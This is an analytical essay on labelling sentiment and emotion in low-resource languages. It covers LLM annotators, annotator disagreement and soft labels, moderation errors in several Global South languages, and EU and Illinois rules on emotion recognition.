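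These models are old, and newer ones do better in some African languages. But models don't fully match people even on familiar kinds of text. In *What About Emotions?* (2025), the emotion labels that GPT-4o, Mistral and Gemini gave app reviews agreed only moderately with human labels (0.56 to 0.62). Combining the three models' answers gave the best results. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which models matched or beat crowd workers at labelling emotion, but others in which small changes to the prompt changed the labels.

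Human labels can also be unreliable. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) studied evaluative language in English and found both human and LLM labels too inconsistent to train a classifier. The human annotators weren't native English speakers, which may have contributed to the inconsistency.

### GPT-4 as a Marathi annotator

Marathi has about 83 million speakers but little data labelled for emotion. For *L3Cube-MahaEmotions*, Kowtal and Joshi (2025) took 15,000 Marathi sentences, mostly from Twitter, and had GPT-4 label about 12,000 of them for training. They instructed it, in a single prompt, to translate each sentence into English and then choose one of 11 labels, including pride, respect and sarcasm. People labelled the other 3,000 sentences, half of which made up the final test set.

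In Kowtal and Joshi's paper, GPT-4 matched the human test labels 86% of the time when it translated first and 83% when it didn't. (The paper's text gives the gain as 6 points, but its table shows 3.) Translation can also make a label worse. In the paper's example, a speaker asks a man named Sattar whether he understands the pain of farmers in the Marathwada region. The model labelled the question as sarcasm without translation and as sadness after translating it. Kowtal and Joshi use the example to illustrate their method, but sarcasm seems at least as plausible for such a pointed question.

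A small Marathi model trained on GPT-4's labels scored only 63%. If GPT-4 was as accurate on the training sentences as on the test, about 1,700 of its labels were wrong, but that alone probably doesn't explain a 23-point drop. The small model also had fewer than 200 examples each of fear and sarcasm. To find out how much the labels matter, the team could train the same model twice on the 1,500 validation sentences, once with the human labels and once with GPT-4's.

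GPT-4 also seems to have drawn the line between anger and disgust differently from the human annotators. It used "disgust" 2,117 times and "anger" 1,257 times in the training set, while people used "disgust" 359 times and "anger" 444 times in the other two sets. The sets contain different sentences, but if they were split at random, sets this large are unlikely to differ so much by chance. Kowtal and Joshi merged the two emotions when they scored the models, so the 86% doesn't reflect any confusion between them.

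### Why model labels can be circular

A model trained on another model's labels tends to learn that model's mistakes. In the Marathi project, people labelled the test set, so testing could at least reveal those mistakes. If a model labels the test set too, the mistakes can count as correct answers.

Suppose native speakers would label 200 of 1,000 messages negative because they are veiled complaints, but a labelling model marks those 200 as neutral and labels the other 800 correctly. If researchers test systems against the model's labels, a system that copies the model scores 100%, though it is right about only 80% of the messages. A system that agrees with native speakers on every message scores 80%. Researchers who relied on this test would choose the worse system, and labelling more messages in the same way wouldn't change the result.

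Having several models vote on a label removes some random errors, but not errors the models share. In CUE-Bench, even labels that two models agreed on were sometimes wrong.

*Multilingual Multi-Label Emotion Classification at Scale with Synthetic Data* (2026) uses more than a million artificial training examples in 23 languages, including Swahili and Punjabi. Such data can be useful for training, but it won't include a local way of complaining that the generating model never learned. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) used GPT-4.1 for evaluation, to check whether generated text had the intended sentiment. A method could do well on this test by producing text that GPT-4.1 labels positive, even if native speakers wouldn't.

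### Where the shortcuts are good enough

Translation or model labels are probably good enough to sort product reviews into positive and negative in a language that current models handle well. Reviewers usually say whether they liked something, and polarity survives translation better than finer emotions do. But none of these experiments tested translated product reviews, so a company should still have native speakers label a random sample to check the system's accuracy. If the system is right on 80% of 400 reviews, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way.

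A sample can also correct an estimate for a whole collection. Suppose a model marks 30% of 10,000 reviews as negative. Native speakers check some from each group and find that 80% of the reviews marked negative really are, as are 10% of the rest. The estimated share of negative reviews is:

0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.31

The model's errors nearly cancel out here. If polite wording hid complaints in 25% of the rest, the true share would be about 0.42, and the company wouldn't know without the sample.

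Translation and machine-made labels are much less reliable for sarcasm, dialect, intensity and fine emotion categories. They are also a poor basis for comparing cultures, because translation can remove the differences researchers are looking for and a model may apply one culture's reading to all of them. A team that can get only a few hundred native labels should generally use them for testing, because a good test will reveal flaws in the training labels, but flaws in the test labels may go unnoticed.

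## Whose reading should be the correct label when people disagree?

Testing a system on a few hundred labels from native speakers requires a rule for when those speakers disagree. NaijaSenti and AfriSenti mostly used majority votes, with extra rules for the hardest tweets. Other researchers keep every annotator's answer, and some let people from the writer's own community decide the label.

### The case for a single label

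Some disagreement is error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from lapses of attention, unclear instructions or administrative mistakes. If one annotator in three overlooks the word "not", the other two should outvote them. A single label also suits decisions that allow only one answer, such as whether to pass a complaint to a manager.

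A drawback of using the majority's label is that people who disagree with it are often not mistaken. For *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024), an expert examined samples of disputed posts from two collections, one about sexism and one about emotion, and judged most of the minority labels to be valid opinions. This is only one expert's view, with GPT-3.5 as a second opinion, but it casts doubt on the usual assumption that the majority is right.

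### Six positives and four negatives

If six annotators from group A label a message positive and four from group B label it negative, a majority vote records only "positive" and discards group B's reading.

A *soft label* keeps the shares, 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative. The model outputs a probability p that the message is positive, and training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

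loss = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The slope of this loss is −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.6. With the majority label, the loss is −ln(p), which keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label.

| p | Loss, majority label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The soft label still doesn't show which group gave which labels. If group A had split four to two and group B two to two, the label would again be 0.6. A system given each annotator's group could match all ten annotators when the groups disagree completely, but only six when they split this way.

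The soft label of 0.6 also depends on whom the team hired. If it had hired four people from group A and six from group B, and each group's opinions stayed the same, the soft label would be 0.4 and the majority label would be "negative".

### What soft labels change in practice

*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) tested soft labels on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether its comments were sexist. Fine-tuning on soft labels instead of majority labels left macro-F1 largely unchanged. It brought the models' predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. The models also couldn't reliably identify contested comments, so a company couldn't count on them to flag messages that people would dispute.

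The choice of standard can change how systems rank. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe a 2023 contest on sexism in English and Spanish tweets. The team that came first when the organisers scored definite answers came 14th to 16th when they scored predictions of the share of annotators who would choose each label.

Majority voting also gives some people less say than others. Each of Bazaid and Zubiaga's three groups had two men and one woman. Whenever both men disagreed with the woman about whether a comment was sexist, the men's answer became the majority label.

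### Different disagreements with the same soft label

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer, but it doesn't explain why they disagreed. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) returned to the three research assistants who had labelled Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The table shows three ways three annotators could produce the same soft label.

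| Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Share for fear | Share for anticipation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | No emotion | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear | Fear | Anticipation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Fear and anticipation | Fear | Left blank | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the top row, one reader sees anticipation as well as fear, while in the middle row, one reader sees anticipation instead of fear. The bottom row gives the same shares only if the blank counts as "no emotion", but the annotator may have skipped the passage.

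The Hemingway labels contain all these kinds of disagreement. The two annotators who labelled most of the book chose the same first emotion for 42% of passages and at least one emotion in common for 62%. When one of them chose anger, the other chose disgust 2.4 times as often as usual, which suggests that the categories overlap. When that same annotator chose fear, the other chose anticipation 1.5 times as often as usual. But each annotator gave both fear and anticipation to the same passage less often than expected by chance, so these two labels look more like rival readings.

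The remaining annotator labelled only 184 of the 1,677 passages. This person's agreement with one of the others was 0.08 over the whole book but 0.39 on those 184 passages, so much of the apparent disagreement came from passages this person hadn't labelled. But 0.39 can't be taken as the figure for the whole book, because the 184 passages were probably easier. The other two annotators also agreed better with each other on them (0.49 against 0.38).

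Öhman and colleagues also analysed the English ratings in BRIGHTER, separating disagreement about whether an emotion is present from disagreement about how strong it is. Disagreement about presence was about twice as high for fear and anxiety as for anger. Among people who saw an emotion, disagreement about its strength varied much less between emotions. A team could therefore get a low agreement score for fear even if everyone who noticed it rated its strength similarly.

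### Modelling individuals and clusters

A model can preserve each annotator's label by having a separate output for each annotator. In the invented example, it would have ten outputs, and for this message six would be trained to predict "positive" and four "negative". But each output needs enough labels to learn from. In the Nigerian Pidgin part of AfriSenti, one of the 11 annotators supplied 7,982 labels and another only 676.

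Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tried grouping annotators who tend to agree. For Pidgin, the method works as follows:

1. Calculate kappa for each pair of annotators, using the tweets that both labelled.
2. Treat 1 minus kappa as the distance between them, and let an algorithm sort the 11 people into three clusters.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster.
4. Train a model to predict all three clusters' labels, then take a majority vote of its predictions.

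The study used 40 datasets, nearly all in African languages. The table shows average macro-F1 for a model trained on majority labels and for three ways of modelling clusters. The ensemble trains a separate model for each cluster, while the other two train one model with several outputs.

| Task | Majority vote | Ensemble | Multi-label | Multitask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 50.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
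| Emotion | 45.1 | 41.6 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 69.0 | 73.6 | 73.9 |

The gain for sentiment is doubtful. In Pidgin, Mozambican Portuguese, Kinyarwanda and Yorùbá, the majority-vote model scored almost exactly what it would have by always giving the most common label, so its training seems to have failed. In the other eight languages, majority voting averaged 52.6, ahead of the multi-label design (48.3) and the multitask one (47.9), though some of the cluster models seem to have failed too. The gain for hate speech is more believable. The multitask design still beats majority voting by 72.5 to 66.1 after excluding English and Zulu, where the majority-vote model did no better than giving the same label every time.

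It is also unclear how much the clustering itself contributed. Most datasets had only as many annotators as labels per text, so each annotator counted as a "cluster". Annotators were actually grouped in 15 datasets, where the multitask design averaged 64.1 with clusters and 57.2 with individual annotators. More than four fifths of that difference comes from the sentiment datasets in Pidgin, Mozambican Portuguese and Moroccan Arabic. In the other 12, clustering added about 1.5 points.

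A more basic problem is that Belay and colleagues scored every method against the majority label. A model could predict a minority cluster's readings perfectly without scoring any higher, because the last step takes a majority vote. The results suggest that several sets of labels can help a model predict the majority label, but not that the model represents minorities well. The annotators were also anonymous, so we can't tell whether the members of a cluster share a region, a generation or a misunderstanding of the instructions.

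### Complete disagreement within one culture

For *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked Arabic speakers from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria to judge chatbot answers to 1,623 sensitive questions. Three annotators per answer rated how appropriate it was for an Arabic-speaking audience, from 1 to 5, and explained why. The question of whose judgment counts applies to these ratings as it does to sentiment labels.

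The team picked the 50 most contested answers by how widely their three ratings were spread, and three ratings are most spread out when they are 1, 1, 5 or 1, 5, 5. It is therefore not very surprising that each of the 50 received both a 1 and a 5. These answers are only about 0.5% of the total, and 74% of all pairs of ratings were within one point of each other.

The annotators' written reasons are better evidence of real disagreement. One annotator gave an answer to "Does God create evil?" a 5 for making a precise theological distinction, while another gave it a 1 for contradicting belief in divine decree. When a model refused to write a post about the harms of the hijab, two annotators gave the refusal a 5 for respecting Islamic values, while another gave it a 1 for failing to do the task. In a story about a woman who shares an inheritance equally with her brother, one annotator found no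 conflict with religion or culture, while two objected that the story praised a division contrary to Islamic inheritance rules.

More training for annotators wouldn't settle these disputes, though it might settle others. One annotator gave a 5 to an answer implying that a man may have at most two wives, apparently without noticing the mistake (the Qur'an permits up to four). Some annotators were also stricter than others, with average ratings ranging from 1.0 to 4.3. A team could adjust for strictness by comparing each rating with that annotator's average.

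Altinisik and colleagues use the mean of the three ratings as the label. If the ratings are 1, 5 and 5, the label is 3.7, a lukewarm rating that none of the three people gave.

### Telling real differences from careless work

Projects often look for careless annotators by finding the people who disagree most with everyone else. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three such filters on two datasets in which earlier checks had identified 15% and 19% of the annotators as spammers. The filters often removed honest dissenters instead. Once a filter had removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average labels moved further from the honest annotators' average labels.

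Most spammers' answers looked statistically normal, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer rather than click at random. So if most messages are neutral, someone who marks them all neutral may look more reliable than a careful reader who notices veiled complaints.

It is safer to check annotators in ways that don't depend on agreement with others, such as repeating a few messages, timing their work and asking for their reasons. Altinisik and colleagues treated a rating as an error when the annotator's explanation didn't support it. It also helps to record blanks, "no emotion" and "unclear" as separate answers.

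If people from one group keep dissenting on the same messages, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) builds a statistical model on this idea. The model assumes that each group has its own correct label for a text, and estimates how often each annotator departs from their group's label. In simulations where a minority made up a fifth of the annotators and the groups often disagreed, it recovered the minority's labels much better than majority voting did.

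It was still less accurate for the minority than for the majority. With five randomly chosen annotators per text, about a third of texts (0.8⁵ = 0.33) would have no annotator from the minority. The simulated spammers also answered at random, whereas Fleisig and colleagues found that real spammers behave differently. The assumption that each group has one correct label would fail for the contested Arabic answers.

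### The writer's community as the standard

The best argument for asking the writer's community is that outsiders can be wrong in a consistent direction, and adding more outsiders with the same bias would make the majority label more stable but no fairer. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes two studies by Sap and colleagues. In one, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them its likely dialect. In the other, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

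*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) supports the same approach for emotion, since readers labelled a writer's feelings more accurately when they were demographically similar to the writer.

A drawback of relying on a community's own readings is that someone has to decide who belongs to the community and who can speak for it. When Dorn and colleagues labelled tweets in African American English, they counted an emotion as present if two speakers of the dialect saw it slightly or one saw it strongly, so a single speaker could decide the label.

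Bazaid and Zubiaga required annotators to be citizens of the country who were born there and currently live there. They had first asked only about residence, but some annotators gave very different labels from the rest. The stricter rule makes annotators more likely to know the dialect, but it excludes emigrants who still use it. Tightening the rule after seeing unusual labels may also make a community seem to agree more than it does.

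The group targeted by an insult may be a better judge of it than the writer's own group. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) collected toxicity ratings for 6,822 posts about groups such as Muslims, women and Asians, with three ratings from members of the group and three from outsiders. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts. Outsiders saw toxicity more often overall, but they more often missed it in posts about Asians.

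Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating the targeted group's ratings as the correct labels. However, some of the 27.5% disagreement must be due to chance, since random mixed groups of five disagreed on about 19% of posts in the CREHate study. Agreement among the annotators was also modest (alphas of 0.30 to 0.47), so three people's ratings are an unreliable measure of what a group finds toxic.

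### How many people make a culture's view?

Suppose 60% of people in each of two cultures would call a certain message positive. If a team asks three people from each, the chance of a positive majority is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.65 in each culture. The chance that the two majorities differ is 2 × 0.65 × 0.35, or about 46%, even though the cultures don't differ in how they read the message.

Unanimous answers from a few people can also misrepresent their group. If group B in the earlier example were evenly split, four randomly chosen members would all say "negative" about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). A team needs roughly 100 randomly chosen people to estimate a group's share of positive readings to within 10 percentage points.

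Labelling more messages doesn't solve this if the same people label them all. Nine people aged 20 to 31 labelled Bazaid and Zubiaga's 6,731 comments, so the labels show little about how Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans in general judge sexism.

### Matching the standard to the use

A company that wants to find unhappy customers needs to know what its customers meant, so it should favour labels from readers in their community, or ask some of the customers themselves. A moderator deciding whether a post is insulting has more reason to consult the people it targets. For a researcher comparing cultures, any single label per message would hide the variation within each culture.

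A majority vote is reasonable when nearly everyone reads a message the same way, or when checks show that the dissenters were careless. For other messages, the safest course is to publish every annotator's label, with an anonymous identifier and whatever background details privacy allows. Researchers can then calculate a majority vote, a soft label or a community's label from the individual answers, which they couldn't recover from a gold label alone.

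## What harm can a misreading do, and what do the rules say?

When annotators disagree about a message, the harm done by a wrong label depends on how people use the label. On a shopping site, one misread review barely changes an average. On a social network, a misreading can get a harmless post removed or leave a threat online, and in a support group it can hide a plea for help.

A wrong label does harm only if a person or program acts on it and nobody corrects the mistake in time. Few studies connect labels to their consequences. Researchers who test models usually don't see what happens after a label is assigned, and those who learn about it by interviewing the people affected can't see the labels.

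### Moderation in four languages

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights organisation, spent 18 months studying how social media companies moderate posts in four languages with little training data. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares CDT's surveys and interviews, and the table combines them.

| Language | Countries | Users surveyed | Interviews | Users reporting a removal or restriction |
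|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maghrebi Arabic | Algeria, Morocco, Tunisia | 111 | 14 | 41% |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | Kenya, Tanzania | 143 | 23 | 22% |
| Tamil | India, Sri Lanka | 147 | 17 | 58% |
| Quechua | Bolivia, Ecuador, Peru | 161 | 15 | 42% |

Some of the posts probably did break the rules, so these percentages aren't error rates. The survey had no English-speaking comparison group, so it can't show that Tamil speakers lose more posts than English speakers. The respondents were frequent users, and about 85% of the Quechua speakers had a university degree. The low figure for Kiswahili could mean that moderators make fewer mistakes in that language or that they check fewer posts.

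Six current and former moderators interviewed for *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) described working conditions that can lead to mistakes. Their employers assigned them posts from any Arab country, regardless of which dialect the moderators spoke, and one moderator said that most mistakes came from not understanding the language. A TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute for each.

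Kiswahili moderators face a similar problem. *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) found that contractors in Nairobi hired Kenyans to review posts from across East Africa. The word *shoga* can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya, so a Kenyan moderator could mistake a Tanzanian's greeting for an insult. The error is plausible, but the example does not come from a known case of a post being removed.

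*Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) cites a policy lead at an American company who said that moderators sometimes read posts that software has translated into English, and aren't told the original language. A journalist in India described reporting Tamil messages that said "I'm going to kill you" and being told that they broke no rules. When the journalist posted a screenshot of other abuse, the platform took the screenshot down.

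A company representative said that the company sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. The rules had also been translated, from English to Spanish and then to Quechua. A moderator interviewed for *Our Content Should Be Treated Differently* (Thakur, 2026) explained that expressing hate in Indigenous languages takes a whole phrase or concept, while the company wanted single words. One interviewee said that platforms often left abuse in Quechua online but removed it in Spanish.

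### Which of these are misreadings?

Many of the complaints have other causes, which more accurate sentiment analysis would not fix. Tamil speakers said that platforms removed old newspaper clippings about the Tamil Tigers, a defunct armed group that some platforms classify as terrorist. The moderators or software may have interpreted the clippings correctly and applied a rule that was too broad. Users also said that platforms ignored caste-based harassment because American policies didn't mention caste.

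The clearest candidate for a misreading comes from Instagram. Content creators in the Maghreb noticed that it instantly hid comments containing "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest"). People use the phrase in prayer and to express joy, but it also appears in terrorist contexts. A researcher at a social media company suggested that nobody involved in training the model had known enough to object. This is an informed guess, since neither the creators nor Elswah could inspect the system.

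Users' explanations don't establish why their posts were removed either. Of 83 Tamil speakers who had posts removed, 55 thought the platform wanted to silence them, 12 admitted breaking the rules and only one blamed a failure to understand Tamil. But a user who receives a notice about "community guidelines" can't tell a political decision from a bad translation.

Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to review its conduct during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. The consultancy reported in 2022 that Meta had wrongly removed proportionally more Arabic content than Hebrew content, and that it may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. This is better evidence of unequal errors than a survey, though it concerns one company during one crisis. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), a study of Arabic posts that Facebook censored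 during the conflict, notes that Facebook justified such deletions by citing its community standards, so some of these disputes are about the standards themselves.

Measuring the abuse that platforms miss is also hard. Thakur fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on English and Spanish posts and ran it on 28,625 comments to six Quechua women with popular video accounts. It flagged 15.3% of the comments as gender-based abuse, but 31% of the comments were wholly or mostly in Quechua, which the model probably classifies poorly. Among the Spanish and English comments, counting only labels with at least 70% confidence, the share fell to 5.9%. The model labelled nearly all of these "misogynistic threats", but most of those were questions such as "where do you live now?" A woman may well find that question frightening from a stranger, but it could also be a fan's clumsy small talk. The data also exclude any comments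 the platforms had already removed, so they can't be used to measure how often moderation fails.

How long an error lasts can depend on whom the user knows. A Tanzanian creator spent a month reporting an account that impersonated a relative. After she emailed someone at Meta, the account was gone in under two hours. People also change what they write. Participants in the Maghreb focus groups said they "think twice" before posting, which is a harm even when no moderator would have acted on the post.

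### Messages from patients

In a support service, a misreading is most likely to cause harm by changing the order in which staff read messages. If software puts apparently negative messages first, a patient whose distress it labels neutral waits longer. Wrongly labeling a message negative does less harm to its sender but uses staff time that someone else needed.

The Nairobi studies of young people with HIV show that models can misread such messages. But the studies tested models on messages the groups had already exchanged, and they don't document a patient who missed care because of a wrong label.

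Suppose a service receives 1,000 messages a week in each of two languages, and 50 in each language express distress (invented figures). The software flags 45 of those in the first language and 25 in the second. If staff read every message by the evening, the people whose messages it missed wait a few hours longer. If staff read only the flagged messages, 25 people in the second group get no reply, compared with 5 in the first. The software's error rates are the same in both cases, so the service can prevent much of the harm by having staff read the rest.

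Misreading a dialect could also lead staff to treat a patient differently. Some classifiers wrongly detect anger much more often in African American English, and a nurse who saw an "angry" tag might respond defensively to a patient who was only worried. This harm is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it in a clinic.

### Measuring opinion in the Baltic region

Governments and researchers also use sentiment analysis to follow public opinion. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Gaps*, tested this use for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Latvia. They collected about 1,000 texts each in English, Lithuanian and Russian, all from Lithuanian news outlets and social media comments, and had three people label the texts in each language.

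They measured sentiment and also stance, which is whether a text supports or opposes a particular target, such as NATO. A post grieving Ukrainian losses, for example, is negative in sentiment but may support Ukraine. The table shows the best score in each language, using macro-F1 for sentiment and weighted F1 for stance.

| | English | Lithuanian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.703 ± 0.132 | 0.787 ± 0.098 | 0.676 ± 0.040 |
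| Stance | 0.760 ± 0.007 | 0.717 ± 0.046 | 0.695 ± 0.138 |

Lithuanian, the smallest language, had the best sentiment score, which doesn't fit the warning about small languages in the study's subtitle. Russian had the lowest scores, although models have far more Russian than Lithuanian text to learn from. The margins of error, which come from training each model three times, are wide. The English range for sentiment (0.571 to 0.835) includes the best scores for both other languages.

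The study's warnings go further than these numbers support. It says that a team processing 1,000 Russian posts a day would misclassify more than 300 "additional" items compared with English. If we treat the stance scores as the share of correct answers, which is only roughly right, Russian would have about 305 errors in total and English about 240, a difference of 65. The study also describes a case, which it labels hypothetical, in which analysts miss a Russian-language campaign against NATO because software misclassifies 520 of 1,200 posts. Its reported gap of up to 9 percentage points would account for only about 108 of those errors.

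Results elsewhere are mixed. An earlier report from the same centre, NATO StratCom COE's *AI in Support of StratCom*, compared English with Latvian. Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues say that the models it tested were markedly inconsistent in Latvian, especially on sentiment. But *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that prompted large language models did about as well in those languages as in English on tasks that included sentiment in parliamentary speeches. The centre's advice to test each language separately before relying on a tool is still sensible.

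### Two equally content populations

Unequal error rates can make opinions appear to differ between speakers of different languages when they don't. Suppose that 20% of posts in each of three languages are unhappy. If the software's error rates differ between those languages, it can report a different percentage for each.

| | Unhappy posts caught | Other posts wrongly flagged | Share that looks unhappy |
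|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 90% | 5% | 22% |
| Language B | 60% | 25% | 32% |
| Language C | 40% | 5% | 12% |

For language B, the calculation is 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.32. To a government comparing A with B, B's region would appear 10 points unhappier, and the government might needlessly look for agitators or send money. Speakers of language C seem unusually satisfied because the software misses most of their complaints. Collecting more posts would only make these false differences look more certain.

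If native speakers have labelled a sample large enough to estimate both error rates, analysts can correct the total:

true share = (observed share − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

For B, that gives (0.32 − 0.25) / (0.60 − 0.25) = 0.20. The correction works only if the error rates stay the same. If people in region B start using more sarcasm during an election, the old rates will give the wrong answer.

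### Better reading also helps censors

In October 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning", which Facebook's software translated into Hebrew as "attack them". The newspaper *Haaretz* reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him after a few hours.

This is among the clearest documented cases of harm from a misreading. More accurate translation software would have spared him and would protect others who are misread as hostile, but it would also help police find people who really are criticising them.

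Some people already rely on moderation software failing to understand their posts. Quechua speakers told CDT that they posted in Quechua to say things that platforms would have restricted in Spanish. Arabic speakers left the dots off letters or used a watermelon emoji in place of the Palestinian flag. A researcher at a technology company warned that users would have to keep inventing tricks, because companies keep retraining their models.

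Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues recommend adjusting the alert thresholds for Russian in tools that look for hostile campaigns, so that the tools miss fewer hostile posts. If that means flagging posts on weaker evidence, analysts will also examine more harmless posts by members of the Baltic region's Russian-speaking minorities, though the study doesn't estimate how many.

AfriSenti acknowledges the risk of helping those who want to suppress dissent. It forbids commercial use of its data, and any use by state actors, unless its creators approve. It also warns against using systems trained on the data for high-stakes decisions about individuals, including in health care. BRIGHTER has similar terms.

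Such terms probably deter universities and reputable companies, which have lawyers and reputations to protect, but they are unlikely to stop a security service. The dataset's makers would have to discover the use, which is difficult because it is hard to tell from a finished model which labels it was trained on, and then find a court willing to act against a state. A restriction in a paper can also conflict with the licence attached to the files, as some open licences explicitly allow commercial use. A government may not even need the dataset if it can prompt a commercial model in Hausa.

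Elswah and colleagues urge platforms to use datasets that local researchers have built, but a ban on commercial use means that a company has to ask the makers for permission first. That seems reasonable if the makers answer such requests, though a small Nigerian firm may find it harder to wait than Meta would.

### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44, which explains the ban, cites doubts about the science, "particularly as expression of emotions vary considerably across cultures and situations". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

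In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission concluded that the ban covers only emotion inferred from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour, such as their face or voice. Under that reading, the ban applies to inferring emotion from how someone types, but not from what they wrote. The article containing the ban refers simply to inferring emotions, but the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, and the recital also mentions biometric data. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article differently.

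On this reading, the ban stops an employer from using software to detect anger in a worker's voice but does not stop the employer from running sentiment analysis on the same worker's emails. The distinction is hard to justify by the recital's reasoning, because written expressions of emotion also vary between cultures. Data protection and employment law may still restrict the employer.

Text systems can also fall under the Act's rules for "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating workers' performance or behaviour and prioritising emergency patients. Developers of these systems must use data that suits the geographical and behavioural setting where the system will operate. A tool trained on American messages and sold to score employees in Lisbon might not meet that requirement. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying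 them to as late as 2 December 2027, so the starting date may have changed.

### Rules on moderation and therapy

The EU's Digital Services Act applies more directly to moderation. It requires platforms to tell users why they restricted a post and whether they used automated tools to decide. The largest platforms must also publish the accuracy of their automated moderation and the number of their human moderators for each official EU language. CDT's researchers couldn't get this kind of information. But platforms can leave out Arabic, Swahili, Tamil, Quechua and Russian because they aren't official EU languages.

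An Illinois law of August 2025 comes closer to banning the reading of emotion from text. It forbids licensed therapists to let AI detect clients' emotions or mental states, and the ban isn't limited to faces or voices. But the law exempts peer support, so it might not cover a chat group in which patients help one another.
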